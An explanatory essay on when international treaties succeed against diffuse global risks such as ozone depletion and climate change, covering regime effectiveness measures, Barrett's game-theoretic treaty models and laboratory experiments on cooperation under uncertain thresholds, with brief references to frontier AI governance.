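# When international regimes succeed against diffuse global risks, and what this implies for AI

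## International regimes, diffuse risks and what counts as success

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies by which states jointly govern one issue, usually with a treaty at the centre. The ozone treaty and the committees that run it make up one regime, and the quotas and meetings on whaling make up another. A regime often has an organisation working for it, but the two are distinct. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, define regimes as social institutions, meaning stable sets of rules, roles and relationships, and keep the word "organisation" for material bodies. They call a regime a "dead letter" when states have written rules but do not expect one another to follow them, as with the many truces in Bosnia. In a regime that works, clear breaches are rare, the injured parties protest by citing the rules, and the offenders do not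 deny that the rules exist.

A risk is diffuse when its causes and victims are spread across many countries, so that no single state can remove it and none bears all of it. Such risks also tend to build up unnoticed, and experts may disagree about them for years before the damage is obvious. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases that escaped from refrigerators and spray cans worldwide, thinned the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Climate change comes from carbon dioxide and other gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, and much of the harm comes long after they are emitted. The worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is that it could cause accidents or help attackers far from the country that built it. Experts disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are.

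A few regimes have brought diffuse risks under control, but many have not. Explaining why requires some understanding of what makes cooperation hard, and a way to judge success without assuming that a treaty's own targets are the right standard.

### Free riding and two games

When one country stops polluting, every country benefits, including those that did nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride, that is, to benefit from others' restraint without restraining itself.

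A simple money game quantifies the temptation to hold back. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) describes it in general form; suppose here that there are four players with $5 each. Each may keep the money or put some of it in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among all four. A dollar in the pot becomes two, but only 50 cents of that returns to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each ends with $10. If one player keeps the full $5 while the other three give everything, the pot of $15 becomes $30 and everyone receives $7.50, so the player who held back ends with $12.50. Each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but if all four do so, each ends with only the original $5.

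This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would gain from cooperating. In the experiments that Hovi and colleagues cite, people cooperate more than this logic predicts. They put in 40 to 60 per cent of their money when they play once. Over repeated rounds they start at around half and typically fall to 15 or 20 per cent after five, but never come close to zero. The stakes are a few dollars, so the level of contributions is weak evidence of how governments would behave. The decline is more worrying for a treaty that has to last.

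In a coordination game, by contrast, each party wants to cooperate provided that enough others do. For example, when ships choose a common radio frequency for distress calls, no captain gains by being the only one on another channel. Cheating brings no gain, so nobody has to punish it. The parties may still fail to cooperate if each waits for proof that the others will.

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on which of these games states are playing. This is hard to determine because nobody can directly observe what a government stands to gain or lose, so researchers rely on judgement. They call a problem malign when each party's own interest conflicts with the common interest, and benign when it does not. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) describes a project whose coders rated each problem on a four-point scale from predominantly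 benign to strongly malign, based on how the parties saw it.

### Obeying the rules, changing behaviour, shrinking the problem

People who call a treaty a success may mean that the parties obey it, that the parties behave differently because of it, or that the problem has shrunk. A treaty can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses "compliance" to mean only that behaviour matches the rule, whatever the reason. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, their factories stopped polluting, and the new states were in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that had played no part in the change.

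Whaling is the standard warning that states can comply with a regime without solving the problem it addresses. For most of the regime's history, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch, and Raustiala reports that compliance was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in a footnote to *On Compliance*, note that the parties kept fully to the quotas but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, so even the compliance record was partly false. Chayes and Chayes nonetheless accept compliance as a fair first proxy for effectiveness, reasoning that states ordinarily write rules they expect to help.

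Downs, Rocke and Barsoom think this far too generous. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), they argue that high compliance may show only that the rules require little, because states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without realizing that an orchestra short of practice picks easier pieces.

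To correct for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent no threat is enough, even that of abandoning the treaty for good. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement matters for any risk where states can gain by defecting.

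Downs and colleagues point out that the American and Soviet governments could have complied fully with SALT II, their agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, while adding 50 to 70 per cent to their stock of nuclear weapons. They also count the ozone treaty as shallow, citing economists who held that it largely formalised cuts which polluters were ready to make anyway. Whether that is fair depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Breitmeier and colleagues report that in one large treaty database, neither shallowness nor the rival view that states comply when others help them to could explain the pattern of compliance.

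The opposite error is to treat non-compliance as failure. If a treaty requires a 50 per cent cut from countries that would otherwise have cut nothing, and each cuts 30 per cent, all are in breach, but the treaty has still achieved a good deal.

### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

Judging success therefore requires a standard that does not depend on the treaty's own demands. Researchers mostly use "effectiveness" to mean how far a regime changes behaviour, or reduces the problem, compared with what would have happened without it. The estimate of what would have happened is called the no-regime counterfactual. A regime can improve on that baseline and still leave most of the problem unsolved, so a second useful reference point is the collective optimum, the outcome at which no party could gain more without another losing.

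The political scientist Arild Underdal, in Oslo, first compared actual results with each of these points separately. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined the two comparisons in one fraction, and the name "Oslo-Potsdam" covers both versions:

effectiveness = (actual result − no-regime counterfactual) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime counterfactual)

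A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything a perfect regime could have. Suppose countries would have cut a pollutant by 10 per cent without any regime, they actually cut it by 40 per cent, and the best joint policy would have cut it by 80 per cent. The regime added 30 points out of a possible 70, so its score is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 40 points would count as the regime's effect. If the treaty had required a cut of only 35 per cent, the regime would count as a complete success when measured by compliance.

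Helm and Sprinz measure emissions rather than the state of the environment, because nature responds slowly: the ozone layer takes a long time to recover even after the gases stop. They then define both reference points by the same logic. Let *c* be what it costs country *i* to cut one more tonne, *d* the harm that one more tonne does where it lands, and *t* the share of country *i*'s emissions that lands in a given country. Without a regime, a government looks only at its own territory and goes on cutting until

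*c*ᵢ = *t*ᵢᵢ *d*ᵢ

At the collective optimum it counts the harm to everybody, and cuts until

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ *d*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all countries, its own included. Many outcomes can satisfy the general definition of a collective optimum; this rule picks the one with the lowest total cost. The gap between the two equations is the harm that a country exports and ignores. For a diffuse risk that gap is large.

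Helm and Sprinz applied the method to the European sulphur treaty of 1985, which asked its parties to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. They had officials, environmental campaigners and academics in ten countries estimate what their governments would have done alone, and averaged the answers with those of a long-standing expert on the regime. For 25 European countries together, the estimated cut without the regime was 41 per cent. The actual cut was 49 per cent and the optimal one 62, for a score of 0.39 (the rounded figures give 0.38). So Europe as a whole would have cut emissions by well over 30 per cent without the regime, which accounts for about eight of the 49 percentage points that a before-and-after comparison would show. The score also covers countries that stayed outside the treaty. Britain, which did not sign, cut its emissions by 35 per cent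 against an expected 29 and an optimal 71, for a score of 0.14.

### The dispute over the reference points

Nobody can observe either reference point. Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, has been the Norwegian and German researchers' most persistent critic on this point, beginning with *Inferences and Indices* (2001). Hovi and colleagues set out his objections at length. A game between states may have several stable outcomes, so theory may not yield a single no-regime counterfactual. Assuming that states would not cooperate at all without a regime makes the regime look better than it was. Experts asked to estimate what would have happened without the regime may be wrong. The collective optimum is, in Young's phrase, "an essentially contested concept", since economists, ecologists and poor countries may each have a different best outcome in mind. Because the score covers only the problem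 the regime was meant to solve, a regime with harmful side effects could score well and leave the world worse off.

Hovi and colleagues concede the point about several stable outcomes and accept that exact estimates often can't be made. They concede less about the assumption of no cooperation, arguing that the experts in the sulphur study knew how much cooperation already existed and could allow for it. Their main defence is that comparisons between scores matter more than the size of any one score. If the estimates before and after a change of rules are wrong by about the same amount, the scores will still show the direction of the change correctly. They also ask critics to offer a better method, and add in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that most others establish at best whether a regime made a difference, not whether the problem was solved. Young replied in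 *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that the measure had conceptual appeal, but that his opponents had not shown a faulty measure to be better than none.

The sulphur figures give some support to both sides. If the optimum stays at 62 and the experts' estimate of 41 moves five points either way, the score ranges from about 0.19 to 0.50. The optimum is no more certain. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage grows at an increasing rate as pollution rises; when they assumed a constant rate instead, the optimal cut rose to 76 per cent and the score fell to 0.24. Yet the score for a parallel treaty on nitrogen oxides also fell, from 0.31 to 0.11, and sulphur stayed ahead under both assumptions, much as the defenders would predict. The nitrogen oxides baseline was less solid, though, because it relied only on the long-standing expert's estimates, without the interviews in ten countries, and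 Helm and Sprinz advise more caution with those results. The two treaties also covered the same region, and Helm and Sprinz calculated both optima in the same way. Assuming that errors cancel seems much riskier when comparing, say, whaling with ozone. The formula is probably most useful for raising two questions about any claimed success, what would have happened anyway and how much more was possible, with little weight placed on the second decimal.

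Different kinds of researcher tend to answer those questions differently. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, observes that political scientists who trace single cases in detail usually find that regimes matter, that economists who quantify single cases usually raise doubts, and that studies of large treaty databases try to separate the cases in which regimes matter a lot from those in which they matter little. Some of the disagreement comes from method alone. Theorists can work out what states would do given certain interests, but they have to assume the interests. Laboratory experimenters can change one condition at a time, but they work with volunteers and small sums rather than governments and economies. Statistical studies cover many treaties at once but rely on coders' judgements, and as Mitchell stresses in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design,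 and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, a fair comparison has to allow for how hard each problem was to begin with. A case history can show who moved first and why, but only for one case. Company records and patents help to date the arrival of substitutes, and air samples can show whether a gas is declining, but neither can establish alone that a treaty was the cause. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a condition for success deserves more confidence when several of them support it.

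## Theory: when a state gains by joining and staying in a treaty

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, and members can usually leave one after giving notice. A treaty against a diffuse risk therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others would respond. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analysed such treaties with two models. In both, a treaty can improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the problem.

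### Ten countries and a treaty of four

Barrett later used a simpler version with three stages, summarised in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). Countries first decide separately whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut pollution, and finally each outsider decides for itself.

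Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 3.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country acting alone would pay 3.5 to get 1, so without a treaty nobody cuts and everyone ends with 0. If all ten cut, each ends with 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from cutting, so they would decide against it. Four members would each gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so four is the smallest treaty that achieves anything. It is also stable. If one member left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. A fifth country gets 4 from the members' cuts without making any itself, and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. Larger treaties are unstable for the same reason. A country that left a treaty of ten would get 9 instead of 6.5, because the other nine would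 still gain from cutting and would keep doing it.

Four members gain 0.5 each and six outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 26, which is 40 per cent of the 65 possible if everyone cut. Every country would rather be one of the six outsiders, and the model does not predict which four will join.

The treaty of four holds together because its members can credibly threaten to stop cutting if one of them leaves. The remaining three would stop because they would no longer gain by cutting. If one member left a treaty of ten, the other nine would each lose 5.5 by stopping, so nobody would believe a threat to stop.

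Adding countries reduces the share of the possible gain that a treaty captures. With 100 countries and the same costs and benefits, the stable treaty still has four members and captures only 4 per cent of the possible gain. Lower costs do not necessarily help either. If a cut among the original ten cost 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but two countries would be enough to make cutting worthwhile, so only two would join and the treaty would capture a fifth of the gain. If a cut cost 9.5, cutting would be worthwhile only if all ten took part, so all ten would join, but the total gain would be just 5. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), finds more generally that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

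The result also holds when countries choose how much to cut instead of facing the all-or-nothing choice in this example. In a case from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, ten countries make that choice, and each further unit cut costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units, and their combined net benefit is 38,000. The stable treaty has three members, which cut 120 units each, and the total rises to 57,200. Under full cooperation, every country would cut 400 units and the total would be 200,000. Applying the Oslo-Potsdam formula to these net benefits gives the treaty a score of about 0.12. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them, but when many countries are involved, a large treaty is stable only if cooperation would gain them little.

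Barrett argues that three or more countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation if they can renegotiate, even though governments deal with each other for decades. In the standard theory of repeated games, which rules out renegotiation, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome by threatening to punish anyone who defects. But when the time comes to punish, the injured states may do better to forgive the offender and start again, and a state considering defection can foresee this.

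### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

The members can change these incentives by restricting trade with outsiders. Suppose that the restriction costs both sides 0.5 for each pair of countries it separates, and that every member has to cut. If *k* of the other nine countries are in, a country's payoffs are:

joining: (*k* + 1) − 3.5 − 0.5 × (9 − *k*)

staying out: *k* − 0.5 × *k*

| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
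|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

If all ten countries have joined, leaving lowers a country's payoff from 6.5 to 4.5, so they all stay. If nobody has joined, the first country to do so drops from 0 to −7, so nobody does. Both outcomes are stable. A country gains by joining only if more than seven others are in, and is indifferent if exactly seven are. Joining has become a coordination game, although each member would still save money if it could skip its own cut unnoticed.

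Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for this tipping point:

tipping point = (*N* − 1) ÷ 2 + *f* ÷ 2*t*

Here *N* is the number of countries, *f* is what a country saves by not cutting (3.5 − 1 = 2.5 in the example), and *t* is what it loses from each broken trade link. In the example, the tipping point is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. If *t* falls below about 0.28, a country does better outside even when all the others have joined, and the prisoners' dilemma returns. A heavier restriction lowers the tipping point, but it always stays above half of the other countries, because early joiners lose trade with most of their partners. A government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore find it safer to stay out.

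The tipping point depends on whether outsiders retaliate. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on imports from non-members, and he assumed that all countries had agreed beforehand not to retaliate. If only the outsiders bore the cost of 0.5 in the example, the tipping point would fall from seven to five. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would keep such a promise, because fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs low.

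A treaty can remove the danger of going first with a fairly simple clause stating that neither the cuts nor the trade restriction apply until, say, eight countries have joined. Once eight are in, a ninth gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, and the tenth has even more reason to join. The ozone treaty required a minimum number of members before it took effect and banned trade in the controlled gases with non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg cite work by the economist Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of the ban, early adoption by some countries led others to adopt the treaty too.

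They also tested the idea on German students in groups of five. Each group first played a game with voluntary contributions, then voted on whether to make the gains from trade depend on contributing. In the harder version, the link was profitable only if at least four of the five contributed. When a single vote could trigger it, all 20 groups tried it at the first opportunity, but fewer than half coordinated successfully, and groups that failed seldom recovered. When the link needed four votes and bound those who voted for it, only eight of 20 groups adopted it at the first opportunity. By the last vote, 15 had adopted it, and all their members contributed. The minimum-membership rule apparently works as theorized, though adoption is slower and the players, unlike governments, were identical by design.

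Members must also be willing to carry out the restriction, even though it reduces their own trade. Barrett points to leakage, the tendency of production to move to outsiders when members cut back. Leakage undermines a treaty without trade rules, but it also gives members a reason to shut out outsiders' goods, which makes the threat of restriction credible. He adds in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that more severe punishments tend to be less credible, and that countries may respond with a trade war if they regard a treaty as unfair.

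### Payments, standards and substitutes

Barrett concludes that paying reluctant states to join has, alone, virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. In the first example, the four members could offer a fifth country 2.5, exactly what it would lose by joining, and still come out ahead, because its cut would be worth 4 to them in total. But if they split the payment equally, each would end with about 0.9, and any one of them could get 4 by leaving, because the remaining four members would still find cutting worthwhile.

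Payments are more useful when countries differ. A poor country may gain little from a treaty, yet its growing industries could undo much of what the others achieve. Compensation gives it a reason to join, and makes it fairer for the others to threaten it with trade restrictions if it refuses. The rich countries then have to keep paying, and each is tempted to free ride by leaving the payments to the others. It may also be best to use payments first and penalties later. In the model from *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, rewards work best while few parties cooperate, and penalties become useful after cooperation has reached a certain level.

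A technical standard can change incentives without payments or punishments if it becomes more valuable as others adopt it. For example, a shipowner gains more by meeting a standard for oil tankers when more coastal states turn away tankers that do not meet it. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett 2022) models a clean technology whose cost falls with each country that switches to it. Suppose switching costs 3.5 for the first country and 0.35 less for each country that has already switched. The eighth country pays 1.05 for an emissions cut worth 1 to it, so it still loses slightly. The ninth pays 0.7 and gains. Once all have switched, no country gains by switching back. If each earlier switch lowered the cost by only 0.2, even the tenth country would pay 1.7, and the problem would remain a prisoners' dilemma.

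Research into substitutes can make up for the smaller discount. If it lowered the initial cost from 3.5 to 2.7, the tenth country would pay 0.9 even with that discount, and universal switching would become stable. Research can therefore be worth funding because it changes countries' incentives to switch, as well as for the money it saves. Barrett calls this strategic research and development. If the cost fell below 1 for everyone, each country would switch for its own benefit and a treaty would be unnecessary.

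If all ten countries switch at a cost of 0.9 each, each is 9.1 better off than if none had acted. If the research costs 50, it is well worth funding for the ten together, but not for any one of them alone. Six countries could split that cost at about 8.3 each and still gain. So a fairly small group might be able to fund the research even where it could not have cut enough pollution alone. Barrett cites an estimate that public and private research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, and economies of scale for 22 per cent.

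A danger threshold can also turn the problem into a coordination game, but *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

### Pushers and draggers

Real governments have unequal stakes. In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simple way to predict which would press for strict international rules and which would resist. They looked at how much the problem harms a country (its vulnerability) and how much the country would have to spend to cut its own pollution (its abatement cost).

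| | Low abatement cost | High abatement cost |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger |

A pusher, such as a country that values each cut at 4 and can make its own for 3.5, will act alone and wants the others to follow. A dragger might value each cut at 0.2 and have to pay 6 for its own. Even if all ten countries cut, it would gain 2 and pay 6, leaving it worse off than with no treaty. It is therefore not simply free riding, and it would join only if compensated or threatened. An intermediate country wants the problem solved but worries about the cost. A cheaper substitute could turn an intermediate country into a pusher, or a dragger into a bystander.

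Sprinz's doctoral thesis, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992), compared European countries' support for two agreements on acid rain, using pollution data, opinion surveys and interviews with experts. The results supported explanations based on both pollution and domestic politics, including the opposing interests of polluting industries and of firms that sell pollution-control equipment. Two countries with similar vulnerability and costs may therefore take different positions, depending on who inside each country pays and who profits.

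Governments also have to judge the costs and benefits of acting while scientists still disagree. *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz 2015) compares two successful attempts to form a regime, on the ozone layer and on long-lived toxic chemicals such as DDT, with two failures, on Arctic haze and on forests. It finds that states tolerated uncertainty about the benefits more readily when they expected the costs to be low. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that scientific agreement and substitutes are linked conditions, since states with a cheap substitute may need less scientific agreement before they act.

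### Why members comply

Chayes and Chayes and their critics Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agree that states mostly comply with the treaties they join, but explain it differently. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom set out to cheat, because they negotiate rules that suit their interests and their officials then follow those rules by routine. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. For example, a government may ban a chemical in good faith but have too few customs officers to stop the smuggling. Their remedy is management, which means clarifying the rules, asking states to report regularly, and helping those that fall behind. They argue that sanctions are hard to organise and may alienate the state that needs help.

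Downs and colleagues' objection about shallow treaties also applies to breaches. If the rules are so shallow that no state is tempted to break them, most breaches will be accidental. A record of high compliance and accidental breaches therefore cannot show which side is right.

A better test is whether a capable state complies when it has a strong reason to break a rule. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it, first through a panel and then on appeal. The American government could have complied, and after the appeal it could hardly claim that the rules were unclear, but it kept the tariffs. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European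 ones were due to start. Barrett, who describes the case, credits the threat. This is a single case, and one unusually favourable to enforcement, because trade retaliation can be aimed at the offender, whereas a country that responded to a polluter by polluting more would harm everyone.

Barrett also thinks that both camps neglect the decision to join. In the example with trade restrictions, a member that fails to cut gets 9 if the others do nothing. If they treat it as an outsider, it gets 4.5, which is less than the 6.5 it would get by complying. The penalty that keeps countries in the treaty is enough to make them obey it. Barrett infers that a treaty which can deter states from staying out will also deter cheating, without any further penalty. This seems right as far as it goes, but cheating, unlike staying out, may be secret. The inference therefore holds only if the other members can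 verify compliance, which this simple model assumes.

Countries can still free ride after all of them have joined a treaty, if negotiators weaken the terms until every country accepts them. Barrett thinks this is sometimes justified. When the total cost of solving a problem falls as more countries take part, a broad but shallow treaty may do more good than a deep one with few members.

The two explanations of compliance conflict less once the type of game is clear. In a coordination game, a state that breaks the rules is usually hurting itself, so confusion or incapacity is the likely cause, and help should work. In a prisoners' dilemma, a state gains by cheating, and help without any penalty may only make cheating easier. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about most treaties, since most do not require great sacrifices, but Downs and colleagues have the better argument about a deep treaty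 on a malign problem.

### What the models assume

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Sprinz's acid rain results count against this assumption, which matters most for the role of industry. A company that expects to profit from a substitute may persuade its government to support a treaty, even though the harm to the country as a whole has not changed.

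The models also assume that governments know the payoffs, and small errors can change the outcome. In the trade example, all ten countries stay in if the loss from a broken trade link is 0.5, but the treaty unravels if it is 0.25, and no government could measure the loss that precisely. Young criticised the standard models in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) and proposed another, institutional bargaining, in which negotiators seek terms that everyone can accept without knowing the full range of possible deals. Uncertainty can even help them, because states that cannot tell how a rule will affect them later have a reason to choose a fair one.

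In the models, a penalty is credible only if the states imposing it gain by doing so at the time. Real governments also care about precedent and reputation. Barrett accepts that a state known for breaking treaties may find it harder to enter new ones, and that states unharmed by a breach may still punish it to protect respect for the law. Such motives could sustain larger treaties than the models predict. But governments can also lose their nerve, and then a threat that is credible in the models will fail.

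Taken literally, the basic model predicts treaties with only a few members, but about 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, according to the FAO. Defenders of the model can explain a large treaty by saying that it requires little of its members or that it changed their incentives through trade rules or payments. Almost any treaty could be explained this way, so the theory can be tested only if researchers measure how much a treaty requires, and its members' costs and benefits, independently of how many states joined.

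## Laboratory experiments: cooperation when the danger point is unknown

Laboratory researchers can test the theory directly because they set the costs and benefits. Some experiments study threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing the level at which gradual harm becomes catastrophe. A fish stock, for example, may collapse below some minimum size that nobody knows in advance. In theory, this uncertainty turns a coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

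### A game with poker chips

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student received €11 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1.00. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Each student also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

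The chips stand for cuts in pollution, though the instructions did not mention climate. Ignoring the threshold, a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer and €0.50 to the group, so the choice of whether to buy one is an ordinary prisoners' dilemma. An expensive chip returns the same amounts but costs €1.00, so buying one is worthwhile for the group only if it helps avoid the catastrophe. The ten players can buy only 100 cheap chips between them, so they need 50 expensive ones to reach 150.

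If each player buys 15 chips, each spends €6 and the group is safe. A player who then bought none would save €6 but lose €15 and another €0.75 in chip payments, so nobody gains by dropping out. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because a player whose partners buy nothing cannot reach 150 alone. With a known threshold, the players are therefore in a coordination game.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips. Each chip beyond the hundredth now lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the group, so a buyer who pays €1.00 for it loses money even though the group gains. The group would do best to buy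 all 200 chips. But if everyone else bought their full share, a player who left out the ten expensive chips would save €10 and lose only €2 on average. Self-interested players would therefore buy nothing at €1.00. They would not buy the cheap chips either, since those alone cannot take the group past 100.

In two further versions the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, with the threshold either known or unknown. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither announcement was binding. Ten groups played each version, with these average results:

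| Uncertain element | Target proposed | Total pledged | Total bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four. The wheel then landed on thresholds that those four had also missed.

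Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. This suggests that governments need not wait for experts to agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. But the test was mild, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 that a player could gain by buying nothing while the others bought their share. The game did not cover disputes among experts about whether there would be any catastrophe at all.

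Players who faced an unknown threshold pledged slightly more chips than the others and bought about half of what they pledged. Only 18 per cent of them bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98 per cent when the threshold and the loss were both known. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used their announcements to encourage others to buy, and that many proposed fewer than 200 chips because they thought a lower target was more believable. The players' estimates of the threshold were close to the true average, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the shortfall. The more cautious players behaved no differently from the rest.

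The players still bought far more than theory predicted. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared a game with an uncertain threshold to one with no threshold. Groups bought 77 chips on average with the uncertain threshold and 49 without one. A quarter of the players facing the uncertain threshold bought some chips at €1.00, while players without a threshold bought none at that price. Fear of an uncertain catastrophe therefore increased groups' purchases by more than half, but hardly ever by enough to lower the odds of catastrophe.

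### How narrow the range has to be

Scientists may be able to narrow the range in which a threshold lies without ever locating it exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow it would have to be in the chip game. Suppose that everyone else buys a fair share of the number that guarantees safety. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have returned. If the threshold lies in a range of ten chips, the missing chip adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of €1.50, and leaving it out does not pay. In a range of 20 chips, the expected loss is only €0.75, and leaving it out does pay. The dividing line is therefore

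15 ÷ (1.00 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

They tested the prediction with 500 students, again in ten groups for each version:

| Threshold | Expected loss from one missing chip | Groups certain to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
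| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed roughly where the theory predicted. The six other groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, and the difference between eight safe groups and four could be random variation. The results for the known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 results, even in the share of players who kept their pledges. The papers on the chip game therefore probably report some of the same groups, and should not count as independent confirmations of one another.

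The 15.8-chip line depends on the prices and losses in the game. If the catastrophe cost each player €100 instead of €15, the same formula would put the line at about 105 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would fall on the cooperative side. If the loss stayed at €15 but the expensive chips cost €0.20 each, the line would be at 100 chips. So a group may be able to cooperate despite a good deal of uncertainty if the catastrophe is bad enough or preventing it is cheap enough.

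A game on the cooperative side of such a line had better results. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017) had groups of four play ten separate rounds in which the threshold was equally likely to be 12 or 16 units. In the simplest version, a fair share of 16 units cost a player 6. If the others gave their shares, a player who gave nothing added a 50 per cent risk of losing 25, an average loss of 12.5, so contributing was the better choice. Some groups could first vote on how much each player should give. The vote had to be unanimous and was not binding. These groups agreed about two-thirds of the time and mostly kept to their agreements, but groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had no vote.

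When half the players had to pay three times as much per unit as the others, groups that reached an agreement still split the cost equally. This fairness brought the total cost to 24, compared with 16 if only the low-cost players had contributed.

### When nobody knows the odds

A spinning wheel gives players reliable odds, but nobody can supply such odds for a climate tipping point or for the level of AI capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) studied this harder situation with 180 students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, all players lost 90 per cent of the money they had left.

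In one version, the players knew that the threshold was €120. In another, it could be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. In the third, a student in a separate room, who did not know the purpose, decided how many of 52 balls would carry each value, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. Groups contributed €121 on average with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. All ten groups reached €120 when the threshold was known, but only two did with known odds and none did with unknown odds.

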